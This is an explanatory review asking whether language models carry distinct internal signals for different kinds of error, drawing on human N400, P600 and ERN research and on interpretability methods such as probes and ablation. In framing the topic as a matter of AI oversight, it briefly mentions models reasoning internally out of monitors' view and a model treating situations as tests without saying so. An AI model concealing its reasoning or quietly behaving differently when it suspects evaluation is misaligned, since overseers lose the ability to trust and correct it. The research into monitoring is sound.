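# Whether language models carry distinguishable internal signals for different kinds of error

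## What would count as separate signals for separate errors

Electrodes on a person's scalp record different voltage changes for different kinds of error. A word that makes no sense in its sentence typically produces a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds later (the N400). A grammar error typically produces a positive voltage that begins about 500 to 600 milliseconds after the word and lasts a few hundred milliseconds (the P600). A person's own mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, produces a negative voltage within about 100 milliseconds (the error-related negativity, or ERN).

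Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also process text that contains errors and give wrong answers of their own. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so an error in a text often shows up as an improbable word. It is much less clear whether anything inside the model marks what kind of error has occurred. A wrong verb ending and an absurd claim might produce the same internal signal, a general one that the text is improbable. If each kind of error produces its own signal, and later steps of the computation can use it, the model has typed error monitoring.

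Whether different errors have separate internal signals matters for monitoring models. People can currently check a model by reading its answers and the reasoning it writes before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worry that this will work less well in future, as models may do more of their reasoning internally without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

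The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things that effective monitoring can detect. A signal that showed only that something was unlikely would be poorly suited to this, because it might respond as readily to a user's typing error as to the model's own false statement, and only the false statement calls for intervention.

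### How researchers obtain a brain response

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a continuous record of voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp, usually 32, 64 or 128 of them. According to *Time is of the Essence* (Beres, 2017), these voltages come from fairly slow changes in charge that occur when nerve cells receive signals from other cells. An electrode detects these changes only when many neighbouring cells undergo them together.

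The response to a single word is tiny beside everything else going on in the brain, so experimenters present many words of the same kind. They note the exact moment at which each one appears (time-locking), cut out the stretch of recording around that moment (an epoch), and average the epochs. Suppose the voltage *t* milliseconds after the *i*-th word is

x_i(t) = s(t) + e_i(t)

where s(t) is the response that every word of this kind evokes and e_i(t) is all the unrelated activity. The average over *n* epochs is then

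s(t) + (1/n) Σ e_i(t)

If the unrelated activity is independent from one epoch to the next, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so averaging a hundred epochs leaves about a tenth of it. The remaining signal is the event-related potential (ERP), the average voltage that follows a repeated kind of event. The event can also be something the person does. In studies of people's own mistakes, researchers time-lock the epochs to the button press.

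The first formula has the same s(t) in every epoch. *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges* (Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger, 2025) shows what can happen when s(t) varies between epochs, using a task in which people press one button for a rare stimulus and another for a common one. People press the button for a common stimulus about 430 milliseconds after it appears, but the brain's response to the stimulus typically lasts more than 600 milliseconds, so it overlaps with the response to the press. In simulated data, ordinary averaging produced many spurious differences between the two conditions. Once the analysis corrected for overlap and for reaction time, the difference in reaction times accounted for the effect.

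An ERP alone shows little about errors because correct words evoke one too, so researchers subtract the response to a control condition. *Blind source separation of event-related potentials using a recurrent neural network* subtracts the average response to pictures of cars from the average response to pictures of faces, which leaves what faces evoke beyond the response to pictures in general. For a grammar error, the control is a correct word in the same place. The subtraction removes only what the two conditions share, so if the erroneous words are also longer or rarer than the correct ones, the effect of that difference stays in the result.

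Several brain processes can contribute to a single peak in the resulting wave. Beres, like many researchers, uses the word "component" for the peaks themselves. Brouwer and Crocker (2017), in *On the Proper Treatment of the N400 and P600 in Language Comprehension*, object to this and use the word for the contribution of an underlying process. On their account, the voltage at any moment is the sum of all the components active then, and a peak is where that sum is largest.

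Suppose two kinds of odd word both evoke a late positive component of 4 microvolts. The first kind also evokes a modest earlier negative component, whose tail contributes −1 microvolt in the late period, so the recording shows +3. The second kind evokes a much larger negative component with a tail of −4, so the recording shows 0. An experimenter who counts peaks will conclude that only the first kind engages the late process, although both engage it equally.

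Brouwer and Crocker think this happens in practice. They cite Van Petten and Luka's review of 45 studies, which included 64 comparisons between sensible and senseless sentence endings. In 21 comparisons, a late positive effect followed the early negative one. In the other 43, only the negative effect appeared, although the reviewers had chosen studies that were as alike as possible. Overlap would explain the split without supposing that readers process the same sort of error in two different ways. This explanation is an inference, since nobody can observe the components separately at the scalp, but it is enough to show that the number of peaks does not establish the number of processes.

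### What there is to record in a language model

Researchers can record every number a language model computes, but it is hard to know what those numbers represent.

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes the line that carries this information from input to output, the "residual stream". Each layer adds something to it:

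h_k = h_(k−1) + a_k + m_k

Here h_k is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token after layer *k*. The term a_k comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_k comes from a block of artificial neurons that works on the token's own list. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what a neuron in this block does: it adds one fixed list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. After the last layer the model computes a score z_w for every token *w* in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

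p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The model computes a word's probability at the position of the preceding token, before the word is part of its input. Any effect of the word can appear only in the hidden states at that word's position or later. A researcher can calculate the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, but the model does not receive this number as an input. If a hidden state encodes that the last word was improbable, some layer must have computed that.

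Averaging over repetitions is unnecessary because the same text produces the same hidden states each time, apart from rounding differences. Control sentences are still necessary, because a hidden state also carries the word's identity, its position, the topic and much else. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call hidden states, which are lists of numbers, opaque to human readers. They trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. The descriptions helped them find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 treated some situations as tests without writing that it did. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. For a narrow question such as the type of an error, more specialised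 tools are easier to check.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels, such as "contains a grammar error" and "correct". A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from a hidden state h, and the weights w give a direction in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a random erroneous case scores higher than a random correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. In a transfer test, they train the probe on one kind of error and try it on another to see whether the two share a signal.

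A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. This training needs no labels for kinds of error. Researchers then look at which features become active at errors, and whether different errors activate different features.

Shone and Dunlap point out that both tools need training, a probe on labelled examples and a sparse autoencoder to learn its dictionary of features. They tried to avoid this training by selecting single neurons of the model as detectors. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

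Ablation can show that a model's output depends on the information a probe finds in a hidden state, and not just that the information is present. Researchers remove part of the internal activity, run the rest of the model, and see how the output changes. To remove a direction w of length one from a hidden state h, they replace h with h − (w·h)w, which leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. They also need a control, such as removing a random direction of similar strength, because almost any damage will make a model somewhat worse.

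### Three situations that go by the name of error

Much confusion comes from using "error" for three different things.

One case is an anomaly in text that the model is reading, such as "The keys is on the table" pasted in by a user. The model itself has made no mistake. This case most resembles the reading experiments behind the N400 and the P600.

Another kind of error is a mistake in the model's own output, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. The nearest human counterpart to a signal for this is the ERN. But each token a model produces becomes input for the next step, a complication that people pressing buttons do not face in the same form. If a probe detects something unusual just after "Sydney", the signal may mark either the model's own mistake or a false sentence, whoever wrote it. One way to find out is to present the same wrong answer as somebody else's text. If the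 signal is unchanged, it has little to do with the model's own performance.

The last is conflict, in which incompatible answers are active at the same time. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.48 and Sydney 0.45. It may well still answer correctly, so conflict doesn't always produce a mistake. A model that gives Sydney 0.97 can also make a mistake without conflict. Probability can be spread across words that don't conflict, too. "Canberra" and "The" may both be likely first words, and either can lead to the same correct answer.

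Evidence about one of these situations does not carry over to the others. A model could have an excellent signal for bad grammar in a user's message and none for its own false answers.

### From detecting an error to using its type

Evidence for typed error monitoring comes in four levels. The weakest is that the error is detectable, meaning that the hidden states differ in some way between erroneous and correct text. Even this takes care to establish. An example is subject-verb agreement in the four openings "The key is", "The keys are", "The key are" and "The keys is". If s is the grammatical number of the noun and v that of the verb, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural, an opening is wrong exactly when s and v differ.

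If the hidden state held only the two words, with no result of comparing them, a linear probe could compute only a score of the form αs + βv + c. The two wrong openings would score c + (α − β) and c − (α − β), and the two correct ones c + (α + β) and c − (α + β). Both pairs are symmetric around c, so the AUROC would be 0.5 whatever the weights. If a linear probe does succeed on balanced materials like these, the model itself has compared the noun and the verb. However, a single signal for all kinds of error would produce the same result.

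A stronger result is that a classifier can identify the kind of error from the model's hidden state for an erroneous sentence. This still doesn't establish separate error signals, because the classifier may rely on other differences between the sentences. For example, a probe might almost perfectly sort five hundred agreement errors like "The keys is" from five hundred absurdities like "The mechanic repaired the rice". If every agreement error ends in a verb and every absurdity ends in a noun, the probe could succeed by telling verbs from nouns, even if the model doesn't respond to the errors at all.

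Balancing each set separately does not help, because the two sets still use different words. A better check is to run the trained probe on correct sentences with the same structure, "The keys are" and "The mechanic repaired the engine". If the probe still sorts them into "grammar" and "meaning", it was responding to the words rather than the errors.

Experimenters can also place both errors at the same word, as in "The dogs barks" and "The table barks", with "The dog barks" as the control. Attention still carries information about "dogs" and "table" into the hidden state at "barks", so those words also have to appear in correct sentences. If the absurd sentences are more surprising than the ungrammatical ones, a probe that detects only surprisal can tell the two kinds apart. The two sets of sentences therefore need to match on surprisal, or the analysis has to account for it.

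The next step is a transfer test, which checks whether the signals are separable. If they are, a probe trained to tell agreement errors from correct sentences would drop to an AUROC near 0.5 on absurdities, and vice versa. A probe that relied on some quirk of its training sentences would also fail to transfer, so each probe must also work on new sentences with its own kind of error. Successful transfer is ambiguous too, because the shared signal may only be improbability.

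Ablation offers a firmer test. Suppose that removing one direction makes agreement errors undetectable but leaves absurdities detectable. A single signal for both kinds of error could still explain this if absurdities are more blatant, because weakening the signal would hide the subtler errors first. But if removing another direction makes absurdities undetectable and leaves agreement errors detectable, the two results form a double dissociation. A single signal then becomes very hard to defend, because agreement errors would have to be harder to detect than absurdities in one case and easier in the other.

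The strongest evidence would be that later layers use each signal only for its own kind of error. When a model is asked to proofread, removing the grammar signal from a middle layer should make it miss the error in "The keys is" but still flag "The mechanic repaired the rice." Removing the meaning signal should have the opposite effect. Adding the grammar signal while the model processes a correct sentence should make it report a grammar error that is not there. Signals can be separable without having these effects, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. A monitor outside the model could still use that information, but the model itself would not be monitoring its errors by type.

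## The brain's responses to errors of meaning and of grammar

Researchers first reported the N400 in 1980 and the P600 in the early 1990s. The contrast between them is the classic evidence that the brain separates errors of meaning from errors of grammar.

### The N400

An unexpected event usually evokes the P300, a positive voltage that appears some 300 to 600 milliseconds later. Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, studied the response when the unexpected event is a word that makes no sense. Their participants silently read 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second. In the first experiment, a random quarter of the sentences ended in a moderately odd word, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall". In the second, new participants read stranger endings, such as "He took a sip from the transmitter".

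The odd endings evoked a negative wave instead of a P300. The wave began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 400. All twelve participants in the second experiment showed it. The stranger endings evoked a larger wave than the moderately odd ones at all three electrodes, placed towards the front, at the centre and towards the back of the head. Later studies found that, for written words, the wave is largest over the centre and back of the scalp.

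In a third experiment every sentence made sense, but a quarter of the final words appeared in letters three times as tall as the rest. These words evoked a series of positive waves, the last of which peaked at about 560 milliseconds. Kutas and Hillyard then mixed the two oddities at random, so that some words were absurd, some were large and some were both. They measured each response as an area, in microvolt-milliseconds. Large letters added 753 units of late positive response to sensible words and 794 to absurd ones. Absurdity added 1,213 units of N400 to small words and 955 to large ones, a difference well within the measurement error. The brain was therefore doing more than registering that something unexpected had appeared.

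Every content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) normally evokes an N400, but a word that fits evokes a smaller one. The 1980 experiments showed the extra N400 that an odd word evokes compared with a fitting one. Kutas and Hillyard suggested that the N400 might mark a "second look" at a word that had interrupted the reader, but if so, a fitting word should not evoke one.

The size of the N400 depends largely on how predictable the word is. Researchers measure predictability by giving people the beginning of a sentence and asking them to complete it. The share who choose a given word is its cloze probability. Kutas and Hillyard (1984), in *Brain potentials during reading reflect word expectancy and semantic association*, found that the N400 shrinks almost linearly as cloze probability rises. After "He spread the warm bread with", the word "honey" should therefore evoke a larger N400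 than "butter", although neither word is an error. Predictability can't fully explain the N400's size, though. Hardly anybody would complete "He took a sip from the" with "waterfall" or "transmitter", yet "transmitter" evoked the larger response.

Many factors other than errors change the size of the N400. It is larger for rare words than for common ones, and smaller when a word is repeated or follows a related word, as when "honey" follows "bee" in a list of words. Pronounceable nonwords such as "flom" also evoke an N400, as do pictures, faces and everyday sounds. The timing of the peak hardly changes, except with age, illness or how well a person knows the language.

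Factual errors raise the N400 in much the same way as absurdities. In *Integration of Word Meaning and World Knowledge in Language Comprehension*, Hagoort, Hald and colleagues (2004) had Dutch people read that Dutch trains are yellow, white or sour. The readers knew that the trains are yellow, so "white" made the sentence meaningful but false, whereas "sour" doesn't apply to trains at all. Both words raised the N400 at about the same time and by a similar amount.

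The N400 seems to grow with the difficulty of relating a word to its context and to what the reader knows, and falsehood is only one source of that difficulty. "Building" evokes a larger N400 than "bird" after "A sparrow is a", where "building" makes the sentence false and "bird" makes it true. It also does so after "A sparrow is not a", where the truth values are reversed. Later studies found that negation can influence the N400 when the negative sentence is a natural thing to say. An N400 by itself therefore does not show whether a word made the sentence false, was absurd, or was merely unexpected.

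### The P600

Grammar errors have much less effect on the N400 than errors of meaning do. In *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, Kutas and Hillyard (1983) put both kinds of error into prose passages. The absurd words evoked a large N400, while the grammar errors evoked smaller and less consistent responses with a different distribution over the scalp. Beres gives "All turtles have four leg" as an example of an error that does not produce the N400 effect.

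Grammar errors do reliably evoke a later response, a positive wave. *Event-related brain potentials elicited by syntactic anomaly* (Osterhout and Holcomb, 1992) first reported it, for sentences such as "The broker persuaded to sell the stock was tall". Most readers take "persuaded" as the main verb and expect to learn whom the broker persuaded. The wave follows the word "to", where that reading fails. The sentence is nonetheless correct, and means that a broker whom somebody persuaded to sell the stock was tall. Researchers call such sentences garden paths.

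Hagoort, Brown and Groothusen (1993), in *The syntactic positive shift (SPS) as an ERP measure of syntactic processing*, tested three kinds of outright grammatical error in Dutch. Participants only had to read the sentences. One kind of error was a failure of agreement, as in "The spoiled child throw the toys". The errors evoked a positive wave that was different in kind from the known responses to meaning. Hagoort and colleagues named it the syntactic positive shift, but most researchers now call it the P600. It is usually largest over the centre and back of the head.

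Errors of number, gender, case, tense and phrase structure can all evoke a P600. Hagoort and colleagues concluded from their results on three kinds of error that the response marks the reader's failure to give the words the preferred structure, whatever that structure is. On this account, a P600 indicates a grammatical error but doesn't identify which rule the writer broke.

A P600 can also follow a word that is correct and expected. In "Who did you imitate?", the reader has to connect "imitate" with "who", three words earlier. Several studies have found a P600 at verbs like this, and it grows with the number of noun phrases the reader has to keep track of. Outright errors probably evoke a stronger P600 than such sentences. Chords in the wrong key and some errors of meaning also evoke a P600, which complicates its link with grammar.

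The brain's response to errors depends a great deal on the reader's task. In *Differential Task Effects on N400 and P600*, Schacht, Sommer and colleagues (2014) showed 36 Spanish speakers sentences such as "El sentimiento profundo emociona" ("The deep feeling moves"). In some versions the adjective had the wrong gender or number, in others its meaning was absurd ("The hairy feeling moves"), and in others it had both errors. After each sentence, participants saw a single word and had to say whether it had appeared in the sentence. This required them to read every word but not to judge whether the sentence was correct.

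Under these conditions the grammar errors evoked no P600, although they had evoked a large one in an earlier experiment where participants judged whether each of the same sentences was correct. The absurd adjectives still evoked an N400, but the effect was only a little more than half as strong as before. The two experiments used different groups of people, but the groups were similar and the change in the P600 was very large.

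This seems to conflict with the 1993 experiment, in which people showed the response even though they were only reading. Schacht and colleagues point out that people who read for comprehension may still notice grammar errors, whereas people who check for single words can ignore how the words fit together. More drastic errors, such as a verb where only a noun can go, have evoked a P600 even when the task drew attention elsewhere. Some researchers think the effect of the task suggests that the P600 belongs to the same family as the P300. *A Superficial Resemblance* (Osterhout and Hagoort, 1999) argues against this view.

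### The case for two systems

*Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* illustrates the contrast with two versions of one sentence. In "The cat will bake the food", the grammar is fine but cats don't bake, and "bake" evokes an N400. In "The cat will eating the food", the meaning is clear but the verb has the wrong form, and "eating" evokes a P600.

Researchers treat this as a double dissociation, because errors of meaning change the N400 but not the P600, and errors of grammar do the reverse. In *Discriminating Between Syntactic and Semantic Processing*, Darnell sets out the rival view that the two waves are parts of one larger wave caused by general difficulty with a sentence. The double dissociation is hard to reconcile with that view, because "bake" would be the harder word judging by the N400, but "eating" would be harder judging by the P600.

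Several studies support this contrast. Darnell found an N400 to errors of meaning and a P600 to errors of grammar. Neville, Nicol and colleagues, in *Syntactically based sentence processing classes*, also found that the responses to the two kinds of error differ in timing and distribution over the scalp. Hagoort, Wassenaar and Brown (2003), in *Syntax-related ERP-effects in Dutch*, designed their sentences so that differences in how expected the grammar errors and their controls were could not account for the effect. Words of the wrong category still evoked a P600, after an earlier negative response over the front of the head, and absurd words evoked an N400.

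Inferring two systems from two responses requires further assumptions. One is that distinct mental processes depend on distinct systems in the brain. Another is that the recordings show the true size of each response. Brouwer and Crocker think the tail of an N400 can cancel a P600 at the scalp. If this happens with "bake", the P600 half of the double dissociation is an artefact of the overlap between the two responses.

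### Both errors in one word

Another way to test for separate systems is to put both errors into the same word, as in "The cat will baking the food". Electrical fields add where they meet. Suppose that separate groups of nerve cells produce the N400 and the P600, and that the processes behind them do not affect each other. The response to a double error should then be the sum of the responses to the single errors:

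b(t) = s(t) + g(t)

Here s(t) is the extra voltage that an error of meaning evokes compared with a correct word, g(t) is the extra voltage for an error of grammar, and b(t) is the extra voltage for both at once.

An additive result is consistent with two independent systems but doesn't prove that they exist, because a single system whose response was proportional to the total difficulty would also produce a sum. Additivity is evidence for two systems only when combined with the differences in timing and polarity.

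A non-additive result has more than one explanation too. Both errors may activate the same nerve cells, which are already close to their maximum response after one error, so b is smaller than the sum. Or the errors may activate two systems that influence each other, which can make b smaller or larger than the sum.

Additivity can also be partial. Valentine (2013), in *Event-Related Potential Additivity as an Index of Overlap in Neurocognitive Resources*, devised an index that is 1 when the responses add perfectly and 0 when they overlap completely. The index was 0.85 for words with both a grammar error and unexpected capitals, but only 0.42 when the capitals were combined with a change in colour and 0.20 with a change in font. This is roughly what one would expect if similar features share more brain resources, so the index seems to measure real overlap.

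Osterhout and Nicol (1999), in *On the distinctiveness, independence, and time course of the brain responses ...*, found that the brain's response to a combined error of meaning and grammar was close to the sum of its responses to each error alone. According to Hagoort (2003), in *Interplay between Syntax and Semantics during Sentence Comprehension*, the combined errors evoked a slightly smaller N400 effect and a smaller P600 than exact addition would give. Hagoort criticized this experiment and some similar ones for comparing different words across conditions, such as "baking" and "eating". Other experiments had put the errors at the end of the sentence, where readers are also interpreting the whole sentence and preparing a response.

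Hagoort therefore kept the critical word the same in every version of a sentence. One correct sentence was "De kapotte paraplu staat in de garage" ("The broken umbrella is in the garage"). Changing "de" to "het" creates a grammatical error, because the article no longer matches the gender of "paraplu". Changing "kapotte" to "eerlijke" ("honest") creates an error of meaning, and a third faulty version contains both errors. In all three, the reader can notice the error only at "paraplu". Twenty-four people read such sentences and judged whether each was acceptable.

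In the middle of a sentence, the double errors evoked a larger N400 than the errors of meaning alone, although the grammar errors alone had no significant effect on the N400. The P600 was 1.4 microvolts for both grammar errors and double errors. Hagoort concluded that a problem with grammar makes a word's meaning harder to fit into the sentence, but a problem with meaning does not affect the analysis of grammar, at least where the sentence allows only one structure.

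The evidence for the enlarged N400 is weaker than it looks. The double errors differed clearly from the errors of meaning alone (p = 0.003), but this comparison does not quite test additivity, because even a small negative response to the grammar error would make the sum larger than the response to the meaning error alone. The direct test of whether b differs from s + g gave p = 0.07, which means that if the responses did add, chance alone would produce a deviation at least this large about 7% of the time. Hagoort found no sign of a deviation when the errors came at the end of a sentence.

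The P600 result depends on a correction. A large N400 can pull down the voltage that follows it, so Hagoort measured the P600 from the level of the N400 rather than the level before the word. If an N400 of size n has faded to a fraction r of that size by the time of the P600, the corrected measure overstates the P600 by (1 − r)n. This matters most for the double errors, which have the largest N400, and it could hide a real reduction in their P600. It is somewhat reassuring that errors of meaning alone showed no significant P600 after the correction, because they also evoke an N400 and a badly inflated measure should have given them a significant P600.

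The distinction between the two kinds of error also faded as the sentence went on. After an error in the middle of the sentence, the last word evoked a larger N400 even though it was itself correct. The increase was 1.1 microvolts after an error of meaning, 1.6 after an error of grammar and 2.0 after both. Hagoort attributes this to the difficulty of combining the sentence into one message after an earlier problem of either kind.

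The timing of the waves is a poor guide to when readers notice an error. Hagoort asked another 24 people to press a button as soon as they detected something wrong. They took about 200 milliseconds longer for errors of meaning than for errors of grammar, although the N400 comes before the P600. Hagoort proposes that readers need more evidence to decide that a meaning is wrong because meanings fit more or less well, whereas an article either matches its noun or does not.

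Other experiments contradict the one-way influence. Martín-Loeches, Nigbur and colleagues (2006), in *Semantics prevalence over syntax during sentence processing*, ran the earlier version of the Spanish experiment, in which people judged whether sentences were correct. Sentences with both kinds of error evoked a smaller P600 than sentences with only a grammar error, which suggests that meaning does affect the P600. Friederici, Steinhauer and Frisch (1999), in *Lexical integration*, found no N400 to double errors, whereas Hagoort found an enlarged one.

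The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of grammar error. Friederici and colleagues ended sentences with a word of the wrong category, while Hagoort used the wrong article. A reader who meets "het paraplu" still knows that the sentence is about an umbrella. When a verb appears where the sentence needs a noun, the reader may have no way to fit its meaning into the sentence, and may never try.

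## Errors of meaning that produce the response to grammar errors

Some grammatical sentences evoke a P600. "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam" is grammatical and is absurd only because eggs can't eat. The verb "eat" evokes a clear P600 and hardly any N400, although the contrast between "The cat will bake" and "The cat will eating" suggests it should evoke a large N400 and no P600. Researchers call this response the semantic P600 and have disagreed about its meaning for more than twenty years.

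### Eggs that eat and meals that devour

In *Electrophysiological distinctions in processing conceptual relationships within simple sentences*, Kuperberg, Sitnikova and colleagues (2003) had 15 students read 240 sentences one word at a time and judge whether each made sense. A third of the sentences were sensible, such as "For breakfast the boys would only eat toast and jam". Another third had a subject that could not perform the action, as in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam". In the rest, the verb did not fit the context, as in "For breakfast the boys would only bury toast and jam".

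The verb "bury" evoked an N400 and no P600. After "eggs", the verb "eat" evoked a P600, largest towards the back of the head, and its N400 effect was not statistically significant. Plausibility doesn't explain this difference, because another group of volunteers found the egg sentences even less plausible than the "bury" sentences, rating them 2.7 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale, against 6.5 for the sensible ones.

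Kuperberg and colleagues suggested that readers tried to repair the sentence by treating the eggs as the food rather than the eater. This repair would not help with a sentence about boys burying their toast. The researchers also considered two explanations for the small N400. The P600 might have begun early enough to cancel it, but there was no N400 effect even between 300 and 350 milliseconds, when the overlap should be smallest. Alternatively, "eggs" might have made "eat" easier to process, since volunteers rated such pairs as somewhat more closely related than pairs like "boys" and "bury". In *Neural correlates of processing syntactic, semantic, and thematic relationships in sentences*, Kuperberg, Caplan and colleagues (2006) again found a small N400 and a robust P600 when an inanimate noun was the subject of a verb like "eat".

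Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, used simpler sentences. In their first experiment, 24 students read sentences that began "The hearty meal was devouring", along with sensible versions that began "The hearty meal was devoured" or "The hungry boy was devouring". After "meal", the word "devouring" evoked a P600 from about 550 milliseconds, but its N400 did not differ significantly from the N400 in either sensible version. The students accepted only 2% of the faulty sentences as normal English.

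The second experiment, with 29 new students, added sentences like "The dusty tabletops were devouring". Tabletops don't eat, and they aren't food either. In these sentences, "devouring" evoked an N400 and no significant P600.

The response must depend on how the particular noun and verb fit together. If readers expected a passive verb after any inanimate subject, "devouring" would look wrong after "tabletops" as well as after "meal", but the tabletops evoked no P600.

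### Four explanations

Kim and Osterhout propose that readers analyse a sentence by its grammar and by the meanings of its words at the same time. In "The hearty meal was devouring", the grammar makes the meal the eater, but the meanings of the words suggest that somebody ate the meal. Readers find the second analysis so attractive that they adopt it, and "devouring" then looks like a mistake for "devoured". It evokes a P600 because it seems ungrammatical, but no N400 because the adopted meaning is sensible. The sentence about tabletops has no attractive alternative, so readers follow the grammar and the verb evokes only an N400.

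This explanation does not easily account for a Dutch experiment that Brouwer, Fitz and Hoeks (2012) discuss in *Getting real about Semantic Illusions*. Participants read "De vos die op de stroper joeg", literally "The fox that on the poacher hunted". The grammar makes the fox the hunter, though one would expect the poacher to be. The verb "joeg" evoked a P600, even though its form is right for either hunter and a reader who adopts the more plausible meaning would therefore see no wrong ending.

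According to the monitoring theory in *When Heuristics Clash with Parsing Routines* (van Herten, Chwilla and Kolk, 2006), the P600 comes from a conflict between two interpretations of a sentence. One follows the grammar, and the other is a quick guess based on word meanings and knowledge of the world. For "The hearty meal was devouring", the guess is that somebody ate the meal, which is plausible, so there is no N400. But the guess conflicts with the grammatical interpretation. The conflict makes the reader check for a misreading, and this check produces the P600. For the tabletops, neither interpretation is plausible, which should produce an N400 but no conflict and no P600.

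*Monitoring in language perception* (2011) describes the conflict more broadly, as a mismatch between a strongly expected element and the one that appears. This covers P600s to sentences that contradict a picture the participant has just seen, and it also makes the strength of the conflict important. *Functional Linking Between Negative and Positive ERPs for Syntactic Processing in Japanese* (Tokimoto, Miyaoka and Tokimoto, 2019) describes an experiment in which van de Meerendonk and colleagues replaced "retina" in a sensible Dutch sentence with either "eyebrow" or "sticker". The milder oddity, "eyebrow", evoked only an N400, while "sticker" evoked both an N400 and a P600. The broader theory can explain why "sticker" evoked both, but its predictions are less definite. Under this theory, "The dusty tabletops were devouring" might also evoke a P600 if the conflict is strong enough, but there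 is no agreed way to measure that beforehand.

Brouwer, Fitz and Hoeks explain the P600 without a second analysis. In their retrieval–integration account, the reader processes every word in two steps. The reader first retrieves the word's meaning from memory, and the N400 reflects the effort this takes. The reader then integrates that meaning into an interpretation of the whole sentence, and the P600 reflects the effort of this step. After "meal", the meaning of "devouring" is easy to retrieve, so the N400 is no larger than for "devoured". The reader never takes the sentence to be sensible, even briefly, and the difficulty of making sense of a meal that eats something produces the P600.

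For the tabletops, both steps should be difficult and both responses should appear, but Kim and Osterhout recorded only the N400. The overlap that Brouwer and Crocker described may have hidden the P600. In a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Tokimoto and colleagues also describe, "devouring" evoked both responses after both "tabletops" and "meal".

The results of an experiment by Nieuwland and van Berkum are harder to explain with the other two accounts. Participants read a story about a tourist whose suitcase is too heavy for the plane. The story mentions the suitcase several times and then continues, "Next, the woman told the suitcase". The last word evoked a P600 and no N400. There is no obvious way to rearrange these words into a sensible sentence, so a quick guess should also fail and produce an N400. On the retrieval–integration account, the N400 is missing because the word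 has already appeared several times and is easy to retrieve.

Brouwer and colleagues compared what the rival explanations predict for sentences from several experiments. The table shows some of their comparisons. It translates the Dutch sentences word for word and uses the earlier form of monitoring theory.

| Sentence | Recorded | Competing analyses | Monitoring | Retrieval–integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
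| The hearty meal was devouring | P600 | P600 | P600 | P600 |
| The fox that on the poacher hunted | P600 | neither | P600 | P600 |
| For breakfast the eggs would watch | P600, perhaps a small N400 | N400 | N400 | P600, perhaps a small N400 |
| The javelin has the athletes summarized | both | N400 | N400 | both |
| Next, the woman told the suitcase | P600 | N400 | N400 | P600 |
| Fred eats a restaurant | N400 | N400 | N400 | N400, perhaps a P600 |

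The retrieval–integration account fits these results best, but Brouwer and colleagues devised it with them in mind. It is also harder to refute, because overlap with the N400 can always explain why a predicted P600 fails to appear. *A neurocomputational model of the N400 and P600 in language processing* (Brouwer, Crocker and colleagues, 2017) later implemented the account as an artificial neural network, which at least makes its predictions more exact.

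Noisy-channel accounts start from the fact that people often misspeak, mistype, mishear and misread. A reader therefore has to infer what the writer intended from what is on the page:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

Suppose people are a thousand times more likely to mean "The hearty meal was devoured" than "The hearty meal was devouring", and that one time in a hundred they write the second when they mean the first. A reader who sees "devouring" should then consider a slip about ten times as likely as the literal meaning (1,000 × 0.01 = 10). The reader corrects the sentence, which produces a P600, and the N400 is small because the corrected meaning fits. For the tabletops, "devoured" is barely more plausible than "devouring". If it is twice as likely, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the reader keeps the literal meaning, which produces an N400.

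### Evidence for and against each explanation

Ryskin, Stearns and colleagues (2021), in *An ERP index of real-time error correction within a noisy-channel framework*, tested errors that a reader could easily correct. In "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", "antidote" looks and sounds like the sensible word, "anecdote". Such errors evoked a smaller N400 and a larger P600 than words such as "hearse", which were absurd and did not resemble a sensible alternative.

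The result fits the noisy-channel account well, but it doesn't rule out retrieval–integration. A word that resembles the expected one may be easier to retrieve, and the larger N400 to "hearse" could hide part of the P600 to that word.

Readers may instead misperceive the word and never correct it. In *Adaptation to noisy language input in real time*, Li, Ortega and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by varying how many errors the surrounding sentences contained. If readers correct errors, a text full of errors should lead to more correction and larger P600s. If they misperceive words, they should get used to the errors, and both the N400 and the P600 should shrink. Li and colleagues again found a smaller N400 to errors that readers could correct, but they did not replicate the earlier P600 result, and the experiment did not settle which account is better.

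In *On the biphasic nature of the N400-P600 complex underlying language comprehension*, Delogu, Aurnhammer and colleagues (2025) varied the two steps of the retrieval–integration account separately. Their 28 German participants read that Markus had either sat down in a restaurant or left one. The next sentence was "Before long, he opened the menu" or "Before long, he opened the house door". A menu is related to a restaurant in both cases, but Markus is unlikely to open one after leaving. The house door is unrelated to the restaurant and is plausible only if he has left.

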